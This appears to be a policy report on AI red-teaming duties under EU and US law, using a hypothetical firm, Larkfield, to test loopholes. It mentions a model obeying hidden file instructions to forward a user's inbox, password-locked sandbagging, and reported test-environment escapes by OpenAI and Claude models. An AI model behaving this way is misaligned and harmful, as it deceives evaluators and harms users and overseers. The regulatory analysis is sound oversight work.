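Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defined AI red teaming in two sentences. The first describes a structured testing effort to find flaws, "often in a controlled environment" and with the developers' help. The second says that red teaming is "most often performed by dedicated 'red teams' that adopt adversarial methods". Because "often" and "most often" only describe usual practice, the definition requires no more than a structured test that aims to find flaws. A program that asks a list of 500 harmful questions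 overnight would fit, although that is closer to a benchmark. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thought that the definition arguably covered automated scanning and bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting faults.

Under the reporting duty in section 4.2, the Secretary of Commerce had to collect information from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block such uses. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (ten times the EU's figure), or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

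Among other things, covered companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) and what they had done in response. Until that guidance existed, they had to report "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication.

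The order required companies to report test results but not to run tests. A company that had run no tests on biological weapons could truthfully report that it had no results. Section 4.2 never tells a company to run a test, although its longer-term rule arguably assumed that every covered model would be tested, because it refers to the performance of "any developed" model in tests based on the guidance.

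This is probably because the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law meant to keep American industry able to supply the country's defence. In a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), the Commerce Department described its power under the order as a power to obtain information, require reports and inspect records and premises. That power is much better suited to finding out what a company has done than to ordering it to do something new. It also meant that officials could, in principle, have checked what a company reported.

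### The NIST guidance and the proposed reporting rule

The order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to establish guidelines to enable developers to carry out red teaming. That month NIST published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* for comment. It issued a second draft in January 2025, the same month President Trump revoked the order. The reporting duty therefore ended before NIST had finished the guidance that should have given it substance.

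The Commerce Department moved faster, sending a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed making the reporting regular. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to within six months, would notify the department by email every quarter. The department would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, then 14 days to complete any incomplete answers and seven to clarify any that were still unclear.

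The proposal repeated the order's definition of red teaming almost word for word. But its list of topics for questions to companies included results from "relevant AI red-team testing" and dropped the order's reference to NIST's guidance. That reference was the only part of the reporting duty that tied what a company reported to any testing standard. Under the proposal, Larkfield could have reported its refusal rates from the chat window without comparing them with anything.

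The department could have exposed a superficial test by asking the right questions, such as how long the testers worked and whether they had an email account. Its list of questions was open-ended, and companies had to answer everything on it. Outsiders would not have seen the answers, however, because the department promised to keep them confidential.

The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or large computing clusters, so few would have had to answer. It acknowledged that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". The aim was to learn about the next generation of models in training, but the proposal would hardly have applied to the chatbots that people were using in 2024.

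### What survived the revocation

The proposal was still pending when Trump revoked the order, and his administration cancelled the requirement to share safety test results, as KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* reports. The commitments were not part of the order, so revoking it did not affect them.

The main part to survive was the government's own testing unit. The Biden administration set it up inside NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May 2026 that all five leading American developers were giving it early access to models. The Commerce Department said the centre had completed more than 40 assessments.

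This arrangement is better than the cancelled duty in one respect, because a government tester with access to the model can find what a report leaves out. But the companies take part voluntarily, and the centre has no permanent legal standing. A June 2026 order on reviewing new models also relied on voluntary cooperation, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, its staff were reporting informally to an office of the White House, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

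### The cheapest programme that satisfies both texts

Suppose that Larkfield had signed the September version of the pledges and then trained a model with more than 10^26 operations while the order was in force. Its managers want to satisfy the wording of both texts for as little money as possible. They first check whether the pledge applies, which it does only if the new model is more powerful than Larkfield's best existing model. Assume that it is.

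1. Two of Larkfield's engineers attack the model for two days each. That is the internal red teaming.

2. A biologist, a security researcher and a specialist in discrimination each spend one day with it. They are the independent domain experts. All three use a chat window, since the pledge covers "models or systems" and Larkfield has chosen the model.

3. An employee spends a week on the documents. She writes a plan with a section on each of the five subjects. The one on tools records that the security researcher asked the model how it would handle a suspicious email. She then publishes a page describing the procedures and a short report with the share of harmful requests that the model refused.

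4. Larkfield sends the Commerce Department the results it has on the order's four subjects and answers any questions.

Excluding correspondence with the department, this takes twelve person-days, seven of them spent testing. At €1,500 a day, it costs €18,000, less than Larkfield paid for its earlier, thin test. The model still forwards a user's inbox to a stranger if a file contains instructions to do so.

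The Commerce Department estimated that its quarterly reporting would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, which is about 333 hours, or roughly 42 working days, for each of 15 companies. The estimate covers reporting on security measures and computing clusters as well as red teaming, but Larkfield could easily have spent several times longer describing its model to the government than red-teaming it.

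If Larkfield had never signed the pledges, the order would have required even less of the company. It could have skipped steps 1 to 3 and truthfully told the department that it had no red-teaming results.

A critic could fairly object that one question about a suspicious email isn't "significant attention" and that seven days of testing don't make a "detailed" regime, and most people in the field would probably agree. But the pledge gave nobody the authority to decide whether the critic was right. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The only penalty was bad publicity, which deters companies only if people can see how little testing took place.

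### Whether the vagueness was deliberate

There was reason to keep these texts loose, because in July 2023 nobody could have written a good detailed procedure. One based on that summer's chatbots would probably have missed both the copied voice in GPT-4o and Larkfield's inbox. The first commitment describes red teaming as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and the companies promised to advance the research and to join a forum that would develop shared standards.

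The texts also look like parts of a sequence. When it introduced the July document, the White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The order then commissioned guidance and attached the reporting duty to it. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) reports that Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, has said its drafters knew voluntary promises would not be enough and that the order followed for this reason. Judging the pledge by the cheapest programme that would satisfy it therefore seems a little unfair, because its drafters expected firmer rules to replace it.

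This is a good defence of leaving the method open, but not of every gap. Nobody needed more science to write "before release" into the first commitment, or to require companies to state how many people tested a model, for how long and with what tools. Companies could also have promised to fix serious faults or explain why they hadn't. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and suggest a public report six months after signing. The White House could have asked for such a report in 2023, although some companies might then have declined to sign.

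The defence also depended on the later steps happening. The order lasted less than 15 months, which was too short for NIST to finish its guidance or for Commerce to complete its rule. Buchanan said in 2026 that the federal government would need to act again.

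## The EU duty to conduct and document adversarial testing

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to test them, so a provider that ran no tests would be breaking the law. Under Executive Order 14110, the same company could have truthfully reported that it had no results. Article 55 gives little detail on how good the testing must be. Most of that detail is in the Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply.

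Larkfield's two days of testing in a chat window would fall well short of the Code. A signatory that wanted to do as little as possible would have to rely on the Code's exemptions, on loose words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", and on the AI Office not looking closely at how it had used them.

### The wording of Article 55

The testing duty is a single clause, Article 55(1)(a). In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". Part of this wording requires good testing, but the rest requires only a test and a record of it.

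| Words in the clause | What a company must show | Larkfield's two-day test |
|---|---|---|
| "conducting" | That some adversarial testing took place | Passes |
| "documenting" | That a record exists | Passes, with sixty pages |
| "standardised protocols and tools" | That it used recognised methods | Hard to judge, since nobody has agreed on a standard |
| "reflecting the state of the art" | That those methods were up to date | Probably fails |
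| "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks" | That it was looking for large-scale dangers | Partly passes, because the contractors asked about weapons |

"State of the art" is the most useful phrase for a regulator, who could argue that no leading tester would examine an email assistant without an email account. But the phrase describes the protocols and tools, and the clause sets no minimum for testers' time or skill. "With a view to" requires a purpose, so a company that honestly looks for dangers and finds none has met that requirement. A test that looked only for embarrassing answers would be harder to defend.

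The next clause, Article 55(1)(b), separately requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A company therefore can't find a grave danger, write it down and release the model anyway, which the White House commitments arguably allowed.

Both clauses cover only systemic risks. The Act defines these as risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. Larkfield's inbox fault may not qualify. Weaker models might also obey an instruction hidden in a file, so a lawyer could argue that the risk isn't specific to the most capable ones. Others could argue that a fault in a model that reads email for millions of people can do harm at very large scale. If the lawyer is right, Larkfield could do everything Article 55 requires without looking for the fault.

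Article 55 also doesn't specify who should do the testing or when. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page gives the lawmakers' explanation of the duty. Courts can use the recital to interpret the Act, but it creates no duty of its own. According to the recital, providers should perform the necessary evaluations "in particular prior to" first placing a model on the market, and should do adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The first phrase closes a gap in the White House commitments. But "as appropriate" and "or" suggest that a company could rely on its own staff, whereas the White House signatories promised testing by both staff and outsiders.

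Annex XI of the Act lists the technical documentation that providers must keep. It gives red teaming as an example of adversarial testing and requires a detailed description of the arrangements for any such testing, internal or external. An honest description of two days of testing in a chat window would meet that requirement. The description would still be useful, because an official who read it would learn that the contractors tested without an email account.

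A provider can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Companies that follow such a technical standard are legally presumed to comply on the points it covers. A provider that follows neither must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. A company that refuses to sign the Code therefore still has the duty but no agreed way to show that it has met it.

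### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The chapter relevant to red teaming, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the full text and a statement by the experts who led the drafting.

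Measure 3.2 of the chapter lists red teaming as one of eight example methods for evaluating a model, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Signatories can choose among these methods, but they must do open-ended testing, which the Code describes as a way to identify "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". The Code introduces this testing with the word "including", which the glossary defines as introducing a required minimum. A signatory that ran only fixed benchmarks would therefore break the Code, however many it ran.

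The signatory would also need to run some attacks. Article 55 requires adversarial testing regardless of the Code, and Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test their safeguards under "adversarial pressure", for example by trying to get the model to ignore them. The more a company relies on a safeguard to decide that a model is safe enough, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard.

#### How good the testing must be

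Appendix 3 sets the quality of the evaluations, and Larkfield's test would fail most of it.

The Code requires rigorous testing, which means that results must be accurate within the test, a fair guide to how the model behaves outside it, and reproducible by other people. Benchmarks meet this standard more easily than red teaming does, because other people can't easily repeat a tester's hunches. The Code also requires open-ended testing, but Power's work on audits suggests that companies may favour benchmarks, which are easier to check.

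Companies must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to elicit what the model can do, and must reduce the risk that it hides its abilities during a test. At a minimum, testing must match the skill of likely misusers and the way customers will use the model, including its tools. Larkfield plans to let its model read files and send email, so its testers would need to test it with files and an email account. They would be looking for systemic risks, but a tester checking whether the model could help with a large cyberattack might well discover that it obeys hidden instructions.

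Teams must have both technical skill and knowledge of the danger they are studying. The Code suggests a relevant doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that others use, or three years' work in the field. These qualifications are "indicative", so a company could defend a team without them, but probably not a team of eight contractors with no relevant background.

Testers must have enough time to design, run, correct and analyse their tests. The Code says that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most" risks and methods, whereas Larkfield allowed two. The Code also requires adequate computing power, staff and engineering help, partly so that a software bug doesn't make a model look less capable than it is.

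These standards apply to the full assessment that a company must complete before it releases a model. Between full assessments, it can run lighter checks that need not meet Appendix 3. But it must repeat the full assessment after a material change, and the Code lists access to additional tools as an example. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish the assessment before customers get the new version. Connecting an existing model to email, a case the White House commitments left out, would therefore probably require new testing under the Code. The company is the first to judge whether a change is material.

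#### What the AI Office receives

Signatories must send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must also describe how the company ran and scored its evaluations, how it brought out the model's abilities, and what access and resources it gave its testers. An official could use these details to recognise a thin test like Larkfield's without rerunning it.

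The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 1% of a model's answers in a test were alarming, five random samples would include at least one of them only about 5% of the time. A 95% chance would require about 300 samples. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Companies must also hand over exchanges that "materially inform the understanding" of a risk, but they decide which exchanges those are.

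The timing of the report is a weakness, because the AI Office doesn't approve models before release and the report is due only when a model goes on the market. If the office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must include the justification for release but need not describe the tests. An official might therefore not learn how a company tested its model until three weeks after the public started using it.

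Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years, along with their reasons for relying on a particular practice to meet the Code. They must give these to the AI Office if it asks. But they have to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

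### "Appropriate" and "adequate"

Many of the Code's requirements depend on the word "appropriate". Under its glossary, a company can act appropriately by following best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. The glossary defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. If every leading developer gave outside testers a week, a company could argue that a week was best practice. Edelman described this problem in American employment law, where judges came to accept employers' own idea of compliance.

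The Code limits this by requiring evaluation methods and elicitation to be "at least state-of-the-art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. According to a preamble, appropriate measures will often have to reach that level too. But testers' access to the model, their time and their computing power only have to be "adequate", a word the glossary doesn't define.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to work out what suitable access for outside testers would mean in practice. They considered what testers can do with a model, what the company tells them about it and how long they have. They then combined access to the model and information about it into three levels:

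- **Level 1.** Testers send requests and read the answers. The company tells them little more than the model's standing instructions and which safeguards it uses. This might do for a minor update or a low-risk model.
- **Level 2.** Testers can also see some of the model's internal calculations and train it further on their own data. The company explains how it ran its own evaluations and how well its safeguards work. This might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
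- **Level 3.** Testers can see and alter the model's internal workings, and they receive the company's full evaluation reports and red-teaming transcripts. This might suit a step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the testers' results.

Charnock and colleagues believe that these levels correspond to the Code's best practice, state of the art and more innovative methods. If they are right, a company could sometimes give outsiders "appropriate" access without letting them see inside the model. That access could still go well beyond Larkfield's chat window, since even testers who only send requests can work with a version that has no safety training, read the model's reasoning and switch off the filters. But a company could offer them much less and still describe it as Level 1.

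The differences affect what testers can find. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible requests, so results at Level 1 depend heavily on their skill at writing requests. Training the model further can show what it would do if somebody removed its tendency to refuse. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers who have three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they can't design new tests or repeat those that failed.

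With deeper access, a tester could leak trade secrets or a method for getting past the safeguards, and the company has to assign staff to supervise the work. A long test can delay a release, or the model may change so much during testing that the results describe a different version. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the security and staffing problems with methods used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and having testers work on the company's premises.

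Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the Code requires at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but the Code gives that figure as an example of an appropriate period. A company that allowed ten days would not automatically be in breach, although it would have to explain why ten were enough. Charnock and colleagues also note that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week.

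### Exemption one: a model declared "similarly safe"

Appendix 3.5 is stricter than Article 55 and recital 114 because it requires independent external evaluators as well as the company's own. One of its two exemptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model, as defined in Appendix 2.

Suppose Larkfield released a text-only model in June 2025 after the eight contractors tested it for two days. In late 2026 it is ready to release a faster, cheaper model that can also read files and send email. Larkfield wants to avoid paying for outside evaluators, so it names the 2025 model as its reference and compares the two.

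1. The reference model has to qualify as safe. Normally it must have completed the Code's full assessment, but a model that was on the market before the EU published the Code doesn't have to. Larkfield knows its own model well, which the Code takes for granted, and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. It has no such grounds partly because it never looked hard.

2. The new model's scores on suitable lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the old one's, apart from negligible or harmless differences. The two models get the same score for general ability, and the new one scores a point lower on hacking.

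3. Larkfield must not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause a systemic risk, or know of any difference that would materially increase one. Its managers write that they do not.

Larkfield then releases the model without external evaluation, though it still has to carry out its own. If it makes the same claim for every systemic risk, it also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release, publish a summary or update its report every six months. The 2025 model, on which these exemptions depend, doesn't have to comply with the Act until August 2027.

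The Code has several safeguards against this. Larkfield must justify the comparison in its Model Report and leave a wide enough margin for uncertainty, including measurement error. Larkfield also knows about the email connection, which would let the model act in new ways. This difference should count against the exemption, although a literal reading of the Code might exclude it. The Code lists differences in "capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations", and it classes access to tools as an "affordance" (something that the model's surroundings allow it to do). But the Code also rules out the exemption if there are any "other reasonable grounds" to think the risk has grown. Its preamble calls for "purposive interpretation", which means reading each provision in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks.

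The case is harder without the email connection. A cheap model that does nothing its predecessor couldn't do should probably qualify for the exemption, since outside evaluators have better uses for their time. But the exemption relies on the reference model's testing, and a model from before July 2025 may have had very little. Small increases could also add up. If each new model scores a point higher than the last, and the company uses the last model as the reference, the fifth will be five points above the original, and outsiders may have tested none of the five. The Code lets companies disregard only increases that don't materially raise the risk, but it doesn't expressly require them to measure from the original model.

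If a reference model loses its status, for example because someone discovers that it is dangerous, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessments it skipped.

### Exemption two: a public call that attracts nobody qualified

The other exemption applies when a company fails to appoint qualified external evaluators despite "early search efforts". The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example. It also requires the company to promptly notify any evaluators it has identified.

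Suppose Larkfield's new model is more capable than the old one, so Larkfield can't use the similarly safe exemption. Six weeks before launch, the company posts a call on its website. Applicants need expertise in biological weapons or cyberattacks, experience of testing models, secure systems for handling information, and a willingness to sign a confidentiality agreement. These requirements all follow from the Code's definition of an adequately qualified evaluator. Two groups apply, a university laboratory without the necessary security and a consultancy that has never tested a model. Larkfield rejects both, keeps copies of the emails and launches on time.

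This plan should fail because Larkfield's call was not "early". Twenty business days for the call and another 20 for the testing come to eight weeks, before any contract negotiation. Larkfield opened its call six weeks before launch, so a qualified applicant could not have had the time that the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. An official could also ask whether Larkfield wrote to any of the organisations that already test models for its competitors, since posting a web page is a weak search if nobody reads it.

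If Larkfield had opened the call four months ahead and still found nobody, the exemption would be reasonable, because few people may have the right skills and they can't work for every developer at once. In either case, Larkfield would have to explain in its Model Report why it met the conditions for the exemption. It would also have to give independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It couldn't retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they followed certain rules, and it couldn't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days.

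The Code also requires a company without external evaluators to account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The effect depends on numbers the company chooses. Suppose Larkfield considers a model too dangerous if it can complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks. To allow for errors, it normally releases only models that complete 45% or less. In its own team's tests, a new model completes 41%. Because no outsider has checked the result, Larkfield widens its margin from five points to eight, which lowers the limit to 42%, and releases the model. A margin of ten points would have lowered the limit to 40% and stopped the launch. The Code requires an appropriate margin but doesn't say how large it should be.

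An official could check whether Larkfield chose eight points before or after it saw the 41%. The company must set out its criteria for acceptable risk in a separate document, the Safety and Security Framework, at least two weeks before release, and the AI Office receives an unredacted copy. If the Framework doesn't cover how the margin changes without outside evaluators, the official would have reason to ask Larkfield about it.

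Larkfield would probably find the "similarly safe" exemption easier to abuse than the one that requires a public call. A rejected applicant, or a well-known evaluator that heard nothing, can complain about a public call, whereas a claim that one model is as safe as another appears in a report that only the company and the AI Office may ever read in full.

### Avoiding the duty altogether

Both of Larkfield's plans are attempts at "avoision", a term legal scholars use for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies the term to the AI Act, counting only behaviour that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its purpose and makes economic sense. The paper gives the precedent of seed producers who, after the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, used radiation and chemicals to give plants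 similar qualities without falling under the rules.

Yew and colleagues sort the possible strategies by the company's goal, which can be to put its product outside the Act altogether, fit it into an exemption such as the one for scientific research, or move it into a category with lighter duties. The last of these matters most for red teaming, because a provider whose model doesn't count as having systemic risk has no duty under Article 55 and so wouldn't need to run even a token test.

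One way to avoid the duty is to stay under the threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer could train a large model above the threshold and use it to teach a smaller one that stays below it and performs nearly as well. It could also spread the training over many machines at different sites, which would make the operations hard to count. But the threshold only creates a presumption, and the Act also allows a model to be classified by its abilities.

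A company might therefore try to make its model look less able by "benchmark shopping", which means choosing the tests on which the model does badly, or by "sandbagging", which means making it underperform on purpose. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers got language models to sandbag, in some cases by tying performance to a password. They compare this with the devices Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests. Such tricks would break the Code's rules on elicitation once a signatory accepts that the Code applies, but a company that used them successfully might never reach that point.

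It is unclear how many companies will try any of this. Yew and colleagues present their strategies as hypotheses and found little documented avoision of the AI Act, which was still new when they wrote. They add that courts had yet to interpret the Act and might rule out some of the strategies. A large developer that advertises its model as the world's most powerful would find it awkward to tell the AI Office that the model is unexceptional. Companies just above the threshold are probably more tempted.

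The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worried instead that it would cover too many models. They had written it for about five to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or focus its enforcement on the most advanced models. A regulator that has to read hundreds of Model Reports will have less time to question a suspicious comparison in any one of them.

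### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use its powers over providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office can run its own evaluation of a model if the documents it demands aren't enough to judge whether the provider complies. The maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover also applies to a company that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation. The €10 million fine in Larkfield's earlier calculation is within that limit.

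Besides testing Larkfield's model for the inbox fault, the AI Office could ask for 300 samples from an evaluation instead of five, or for the emails in which Larkfield looked for evaluators.

#### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said it had demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She didn't name the companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely.

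According to Mondaq, the safety requests included questions about independent external evaluations, so the AI Office was already asking about one of the Code's most demanding requirements. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. He considers the office's title for the document, "Simple request for information", misleading.

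Reports differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies. Mondaq says that more than 30 companies received requests about copyright and training data, and gives no number for the safety requests. Mondaq's account is more specific, and 30 safety requests would be surprisingly many if only five to 15 providers have models with systemic risk.

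In an interview reported by Rhein-Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) on 9 October, Virkkunen said that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies. She saw a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure would release products they hadn't tested enough. Arab48 noted that a request is not a finding that a company has broken the law.

The requests followed a series of security breaches during testing. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three of Anthropic's Claude models also breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, because a set-up mistake had left the test environments connected to the internet. These tests were not token exercises, since they gave the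 models enough access to break into real systems. The breaches show that the AI Office has to consider whether companies test safely as well as whether they test enough, though a company that feared punishment for an accident might choose a less demanding test.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). None of these accounts, the latest being Mätzler's from 2 December, mentions a fine, a recall or a finding that a company's red teaming was inadequate, which is unsurprising after four months. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, as happened with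 earlier EU laws on privacy and cybersecurity.

#### Whether the AI Office can check

The Commission intends to test the most advanced models itself rather than rely only on what providers say. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building its own secure environments for these tests and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and Arab48 mentions a scientific panel of 60 experts. The Commission seems to be preparing, but staffing may be the harder problem.

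In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute page, the drafters of the Code's safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but wrote that there were "not many" of them and that they constantly had to meet urgent deadlines. They supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also recommended that the Commission copy Britain's AI Security Institute. The Institute has no law to enforce, but it has recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, hiring quickly and paying much more than government usually does.

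Insiders could make up for some of the shortage. The AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for people who work with providers, including engineers and contractors. One of Larkfield's eight testers could use it to report what the two days in a chat window involved. Companies that build products on another company's model can also complain that the model's provider has broken Article 55. Ordinary users have no equivalent channel, because the general complaints tool excludes the duties on general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security.

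Outsiders may never find out what the Commission learned from its first requests, because the Act's confidentiality rules cover any information obtained under Article 55, including trade secrets.

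## US rules since 2025: legal defences, disclosure and outside audits

Since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the binding American rules on advanced AI have come from the states. Colorado, Texas, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws relevant to testing, but none of these laws requires developers to red-team their models, whereas Article 55 of the EU AI Act does. Colorado and Texas offered red teaming as a way to escape liability. California and New York require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, and from 2028 Illinois will also require them to hire an auditor.

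Suppose Larkfield sells its model in all five states and is now large enough for all these laws to apply. It prepares for its next release as it did before, with eight contractors, two days, a chat window and a sixty-page report.

### Red teaming as a legal defence

Colorado tried this first, in its AI Act of 2024 (Senate Bill 24-205). The act aimed to protect people from discrimination when companies use AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. It gave companies an affirmative defence, meaning they could escape liability by proving certain facts. Larkfield would have had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through red teaming, users' feedback or an internal review, and that it otherwise complied with a recognised risk-management framework, such as NIST's.

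A record of a test would not have been enough for the defence. Suppose an employer uses Larkfield's model to rank job applicants, and the model marks down the older ones. Larkfield could have used the defence if its testers had found this and its engineers had corrected it, but the sixty pages would not have helped if the testers had missed it and a newspaper had exposed it. The second condition was easier to meet with documents, because NIST's framework is a general guide to managing risk, and a company can show much of its compliance with policies and minutes.

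No company used the defence, because Colorado repealed the act before it took effect. The governor signed the repeal on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and the act had been due to take effect on 30 June. Its replacement requires companies to keep records and to tell consumers about automated tools that materially influence important decisions, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It drops the old duty of care and the annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. It also drops the affirmative defences. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* considers that loss less significant than it appears, which seems right, since a company has less need of a defence once the duty has gone. The privacy group EPIC complained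 in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the original act, and the federal government joined the suit, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The legal news site LawFuel reported that a court stay blocks enforcement of the replacement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

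The defence still exists in Texas under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026. A court may not find a company liable if it discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". Colorado also required the company to cure the violation, but the Texas clause does not. Read literally, it would let Larkfield find a violation in March, do nothing about it, and use the March report as its defence in September. A court might refuse to go that far, because the act is meant to be read broadly to promote its purposes, which include protecting people from foreseeable risks.

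The defence may rarely matter, because even companies that haven't tested can avoid a lawsuit in Texas by fixing a violation. The attorney general has to give written notice of the violation and then wait 60 days. If the company cures it in that time, documents how it did so and changes its policies to prevent another, the state can't sue. Red teaming therefore helps mainly with violations that a company can't cure in 60 days, which carry a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000.

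There are also few violations for a red team to find. Most of the act's prohibitions on private companies concern intent, such as developing a system that deliberately encourages suicide or crime, or one meant to discriminate unlawfully, and testing a system can hardly show what its developer intended. Larkfield's inbox fault would not count, since nobody meant the model to forward anyone's email. A red team has more to look for where the act doesn't depend on intent, as with the state's ban on capturing people's voiceprints for commercial purposes without their consent, which testers might well notice an app doing.

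Larkfield's two-day exercise would give it no defence in Texas, because none of the eleven bad answers the contractors logged was a violation, and the defence requires a test that finds one. To that extent the law rewards finding faults over holding a record. It also gives companies less reason to fear that a written finding will become evidence against them, but only in a case brought by the state. A customer suing under some other law could still use the report.

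The Texas attorney general might learn how superficial a company's red-teaming was, but only if someone complains. The attorney general can then demand the metrics the company uses to evaluate its system, the system's known limitations and other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation. In *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, Ferraro and Saber (2025) described the law as a trade-off in which the state punishes only a few intentional harms but gains wider powers to investigate. They expected it to subject many private companies to regulatory review.

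Connecticut's 2026 act lets courts treat anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor in employment discrimination cases, which is weaker than a full defence, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). This approach probably suits red teaming better, because a judge can give a careful test more weight than a careless one.

### Publishing a plan and following it

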